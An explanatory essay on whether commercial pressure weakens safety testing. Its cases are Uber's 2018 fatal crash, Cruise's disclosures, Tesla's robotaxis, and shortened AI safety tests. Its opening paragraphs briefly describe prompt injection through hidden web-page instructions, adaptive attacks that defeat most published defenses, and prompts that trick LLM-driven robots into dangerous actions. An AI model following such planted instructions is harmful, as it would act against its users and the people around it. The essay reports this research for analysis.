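Test conditions are much easier to vary for software agents than for munitions or vehicles, whose testers may have to search a field for duds or wait for fog. Software testers can reword a request in a thousand ways overnight, make a tool fail at the same step each time, and restore the system to its earlier state afterward. A company that sells an agent without testing it with reworded instructions or faulty tools therefore has less excuse than a carmaker that hasn't tested in a rare kind of snow.

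But unlike the weather a car drives in, an agent's users change their behavior in response to it. As they come to trust it, they give it longer jobs and more permissions, so its operational profile shifts toward tasks that the original test may not have included. For example, an agent that first sorted email may be paying invoices a few months later.

An attacker can deliberately adapt to a software agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page and rewriting them until the agent follows them. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out of their measurements. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against these and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

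Robots controlled by language models have this problem too. DeepMind released a set of prompts that try to trick a robot into dangerous actions. UA.News reports 1,500 prompts and a safety rate of 98.8%, while Infobae reports a rate of 99.5%. By these figures, between 8 and 18 of the prompts would still trick the robot. The risk would be small if ordinary users typed the prompts at random, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time and share it.

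## Does commercial pressure to deploy early weaken testing?

A software company can test an agent on a thousand reworded requests overnight, and every carmaker knows that its cars will meet fog and low sun. Commercial pressure is an obvious possible explanation when a product still fails in such ordinary conditions, but the evidence for it is uneven. Uber made a change that let it run more test cars but also removed a safeguard, about five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian. In 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. At Cruise and Tesla, the public record shows commercial pressure and poor disclosure, but not that either company tested less because of that pressure.

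Commercial pressure could lead a company to spend less time on testing, cover fewer conditions, accept a higher failure rate at release or tell outsiders less about the results. Shorter testing is easy to detect from the schedule, but missing conditions may not be, because a test that skips winter can last as long as one that includes it. The decision to accept a higher failure rate may appear only in internal documents.

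### When does a company stop testing?

Each extra month of testing lets engineers find faults that would otherwise cause crashes after release. During that month, the company also pays its test staff while earning no fares. A company that cares only about profit will stop testing when another month would cost it more than paying for the harm that month would prevent.

Suppose a fleet released without any testing would do harm worth H over its lifetime, and t months of testing reduce this to He^(−kt). The company pays a share s of the harm, through damages and lost customers, and each month of delay costs it c. Its total cost is

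ct + sHe^(−kt)

which is lowest at

t = (1/k) ln(skH/c)

The remaining harm at that point is c/(sk). The table uses H = $100 million, c = $2 million and k = 0.2. With this value of k, each month of testing removes about 18% of the remaining harm.

| Situation | Months of testing | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all the harm | 11.5 | $10 million |
| Company pays for a quarter of it | 4.6 | $40 million |
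| Company pays for a quarter, and a rival doubles its cost of delay | 1.1 | $80 million |
| Company pays for all of it, but its tests understate the harm 2.9-fold | 6.2 | $29 million |

The rival matters because the company loses money when customers switch to it. Switching doesn't hurt the public, so 11.5 months of testing would still be best for the public. The last row uses the same gap between testing and use as for the delivery vehicle. Even a company that pays for every injury will stop testing too early if it tests in easy conditions and believes the results.

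Companies can also test for too long. Suppose the vehicles would prevent $8 million a month in crashes by human drivers, and the company earns nothing from this. Delay then costs the public $10 million a month, and the best time to stop testing is after 3.5 months, but a company that pays for a quarter of the harm would test for 4.6 months.

The model treats all months of testing alike, but real months differ. Another month on dry roads may reveal very little, while waiting for snow could delay a release by half a year. A company in a hurry may therefore drive as many test miles as planned but skip the conditions that take longest to find.

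### Uber's fatal test crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

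The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

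The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely. When the wait began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg, and it needed about 21 m to stop at the deceleration that police measured on that road. Braking fully at once might just have avoided hitting her, and would at least have made the impact much slower than 39 mph.

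Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers from the two companies found a way to run both systems together.

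Uber had technical reasons for these choices, and the board cites no deadline as a reason for them. There is stronger evidence that commercial pressure affected staffing. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that using a single operator allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

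In this case, Uber's wish to test faster changed how it tested but didn't reduce the amount of testing. A developer needs many miles to show that failures are rare, and more cars cover more miles. Uber gained those miles by removing the person who might have noticed that the driver wasn't watching. It had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so it wasn't rushing to sell rides at the time.

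Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the in-car cameras, but the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It did not list commercial pressure, though its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to doing so when he described an organization that "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). But Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including Cruise, used two operators.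 Cruise was competing for the same market, so competition alone can't explain Uber's decision to use one.

### What Cruise told regulators in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Fortune (2024), the software had misclassified the event as a side collision. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, so the car would have passed a test of that response alone.

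More thorough testing might have revealed the fault, but the best-known document on the case doesn't address this. Cruise (2024) published a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had hired. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Their task was to establish what the company had told regulators. They left the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise.

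The review gives much more detail about disclosure. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of them, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Cruise of showing it only part of the video and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

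OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the review's criticism of poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers who conducted the review did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived anyone. However, they had not interviewed the regulators, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

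Cruise's concern for its reputation therefore affected what it disclosed. The lawyers didn't investigate whether a commercial schedule had earlier affected the company's testing.

### Tesla's robotaxi schedule

Elon Musk told investors in 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half of the US population by the end of that year. At the deadline, the service ran only in Austin, apart from a version with human drivers around San Francisco. Jacobs reports that Tesla then announced seven more cities for the first half of 2026, including Phoenix and Las Vegas. Condon (2026) found in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that the service was operating in September in five cities besides Austin, all in Texas and Florida.

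Public promises like these put pressure on engineers, but Tesla missed the dates. It could have kept closer to the schedule if it had been willing to release the service regardless of its test results. The delay is only weak evidence that testing held the service back, because permits or a shortage of vehicles could also have caused it.

By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. Five happened in December and January, and two earlier ones caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla had asked NHTSA to black out parts of its crash reports as confidential, but fuller versions appeared in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which remote workers were driving. One drove over a curb into a metal fence, and the other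 hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Until the fuller reports appeared, an outsider would probably have blamed the software for both crashes, so withholding the details may have made the software look worse than it was.

In June 2025, Tesla also told NHTSA that all its answers about the robotaxis' safety, including in bad weather, were confidential, according to Reuters' *Tesla demande aux États-Unis de ne pas rendre publiques toutes les réponses*. The agency opened an audit that year because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). A company may have legitimate trade secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether it tested in fog if it won't publish the answer.

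### The Cybercab examination

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began selling rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an examination the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) estimates that the examination covers 1,000 vehicles, although only a few dozen were on the road. Tesla had self-certified the car, and NHTSA wants to know how much Tesla relied on deciding that some federal standards don't apply to such a vehicle. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points out that one of them requires a foot control for the brakes.

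Tesla has a commercial motive to self-certify the Cybercab. If it sought an exemption instead, the law would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Musk's plans depend on building millions (Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026)). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, self-certified a similar vehicle in 2022. After disputing this with NHTSA for about two years, it applied for an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. In International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, Koopman warns that regulators could take years to resolve a dispute over Tesla's reading of the rules while the cars keep driving.

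NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab on 10 September. According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, the agency asked whether Tesla established compliance with each standard by physical testing, simulation or engineering analysis. Tesla requested eight extra weeks, received about four, and replied by the 30 October deadline. Its public reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential, though NHTSA may still order it to release a public version. The agency has not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard, and Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* notes that such an audit is not an accusation.

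The examination won't show whether Tesla tested the driving software enough, because the federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. A Cybercab that meets all of them could still drive badly in fog, and breaking the rule on foot brakes wouldn't mean that it drives badly. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in roughly the first two months, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

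### Shorter safety tests at AI companies

The most direct claims about testing time concern AI developers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's eight sources said the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of its competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

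Both accounts could be accurate. Automated tests can send a model far more requests in a week than people can in a month, but somebody first has to think of what to ask. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to o3 for three weeks before its release. In its report, METR called this a relatively short time, said it had given the model only simple tools, and expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. A test of dangerous abilities with these limits could therefore underestimate them. The report is evidence that limited time restricted the conditions METR could cover, but not that competition was the reason time was short.

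OpenAI's revised safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements for release if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, a document that normally includes safety results. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety tests. The late model card delayed outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the tests themselves were weaker.

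### What comparisons can add

People studied Uber, Cruise and Tesla because something had gone wrong or looked suspicious, and there is no comparison group of similar companies under less pressure. Suppose nine in ten developers are under strong commercial pressure, and the pressure has no effect on how often they fail. Three failures picked at random would still all come from companies under pressure 73% of the time.

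Studies of other industries offer better comparisons. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. This is good evidence that competition can corrupt a test when the people who want to pass can choose the tester. It applies more directly to outside assessors than to a carmaker's own engineers.

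*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists racing to publish the structures of proteins. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which makes it more likely that the race itself lowered the quality. However, a car company has stronger reasons to be careful than these biologists did, because a faulty car can injure or kill people.

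A similar study of automated vehicles would need each company's test hours, test conditions and release criteria, recorded before anyone knew which systems would fail. Companies generally keep this information secret, and no such systematic comparison appears to exist for vehicles or AI models.

### The cost of a bad failure

Companies also have strong commercial reasons to test well. Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the Tempe crash and didn't resume them for nine months. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its California permit 22 days after its crash. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its staff, according to CarScoops. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding,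 so the crash may have been only part of the cause.

Cruise's $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million federal penalty and $112,500 California fine add up to about 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Fines that small give a company little reason to test for another month, but the risk of losing its permit gives it a strong one. Waymo also lost rides because of its recalls and its ban from California freeways, even though hardly any of the failures behind them injured anyone.

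In the incentive model, such losses raise the share of harm that the company pays for. They give the company less reason to test if nobody can trace the harm to it, or if the harm exceeds what it owns. A start-up with $50 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, so it may test as if the other $450 million didn't exist. Severe penalties can also tempt a company to hide a failure. Regulators can reduce that temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure.

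### RAND's case for early release

If automated cars are safer than human drivers, every year of delay means more deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who had worked on RAND's mileage calculation, and David Groves developed this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how fast people bought the cars and how fast the technology improved.

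The 10% policy saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in nearly all of them in the short term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the gain as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the futures:

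| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference of 520,000 lives depends on the assumption that the cars in the first future improve as they drive more and are about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. Kalra didn't recommend releasing cars the moment they beat the average driver, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing automated vehicles and says that he had no influence on the study.

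The weak point is the starting margin of 10%. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in easy conditions and four times in hard ones, and a tenth of driving is in hard conditions. Their overall rate is 2.2. A car that is 10% safer in easy conditions crashes 1.8 times there. If it crashes 5.8 times in hard conditions, only 45% more often than people, its overall rate is the same as theirs. If it crashes three times as often as people in hard conditions, its overall rate is 2.82, which is 28% worse than theirs.

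A car that is 75% safer than human drivers in easy conditions would lose its advantage only if it crashed more than four times as often as they do in hard ones. A strict threshold leaves room for conditions that the tests missed, so it can be useful even to a regulator who doesn't expect perfection.

Nobody could confirm a 10% margin before release, because showing a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 50 billion miles of driving, according to the formula in RAND's earlier study. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a safety threshold.

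The argument for early deployment can still hold if the estimated safety margin is wrong, as long as the fleet is small. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars did 1% of the driving and had a death rate 28% above the human one, they would cause about 100 extra deaths in a year. Those deaths would be terrible, but few compared with the hundreds of thousands of lives the cars might later save. The comparison holds only if the company notices the problem and fixes it before the fleet grows.

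### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from such a mistake. The company starts in one place and easy weather, measures the failure rate, and adds harder conditions when the results justify it. Waymo began on slower roads near Phoenix, avoiding heavy rain, and later added freeways and other cities.

Suppose a company wants to start operating in rain. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the areas it serves. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to drive about 800,000 miles in rain without an injury crash to show that its rate is no higher. It could put supervisors in the cars, but would then have to estimate how many crashes they prevented. If 5% of its driving were in rain, it would need to drive 16 million miles in total. That would take RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars about nine months and Waymo's current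 fleet about one month. A system with Waymo's current injury crash rate would have a 59% chance of completing the rainy miles without an injury crash, so a good system might need a longer test.

Regulators can also control the stages. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and let them keep working on city streets. When Uber resumed testing after the Tempe crash, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A regulator can act early more easily when the company loses only one stage and keeps the rest of its business.

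Commercial pressure returns with each expansion, because a new city or a faster route brings more customers. The company can resist it better if it sets the required mileage and the highest acceptable failure rate before it sees the results. An independent assessor could keep a record of those numbers so that nobody changes them unnoticed.

A company can limit a release to one city without limiting the weather its cars may drive in. Tesla started the Cybercab service in Austin, but its guide for emergency crews describes driving on highways and city streets at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow. Austin gets very little snow, so even several years of good results there would provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. If Tesla took the service to Minneapolis, the conditions described in the guide would already include snow. NHTSA asked about the limits on speed,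 place and time of day, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026), but the public can't see Tesla's answers.

### Independent assessors

Outside assessors can check whether a company shortened its tests or left out conditions, without making its secrets public. Their value depends on who chooses them and what they may examine. Cruise gave its lawyers unlimited access to documents and staff, but it had hired them to study its dealings with regulators, so even a thorough review would not have covered its testing.

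Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work alone.

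Two AI companies have given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

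Bank examiners work for the government, while these companies arranged the assessors' access themselves, which is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the reformed one. But an assessor inside the company can see things that outsiders could only infer at OpenAI in 2025, such as how long each test ran and which tests the company dropped. The right to publish is most useful before a release, when the findings can still affect the decision, so a short delay in publishing then could matter more than a long one later. The assessor could also keep a dated record of the tests the company planned, the tests it ran and its decision to release. This record would show whether a deadline had changed the testing, even if the company removed every technical result.
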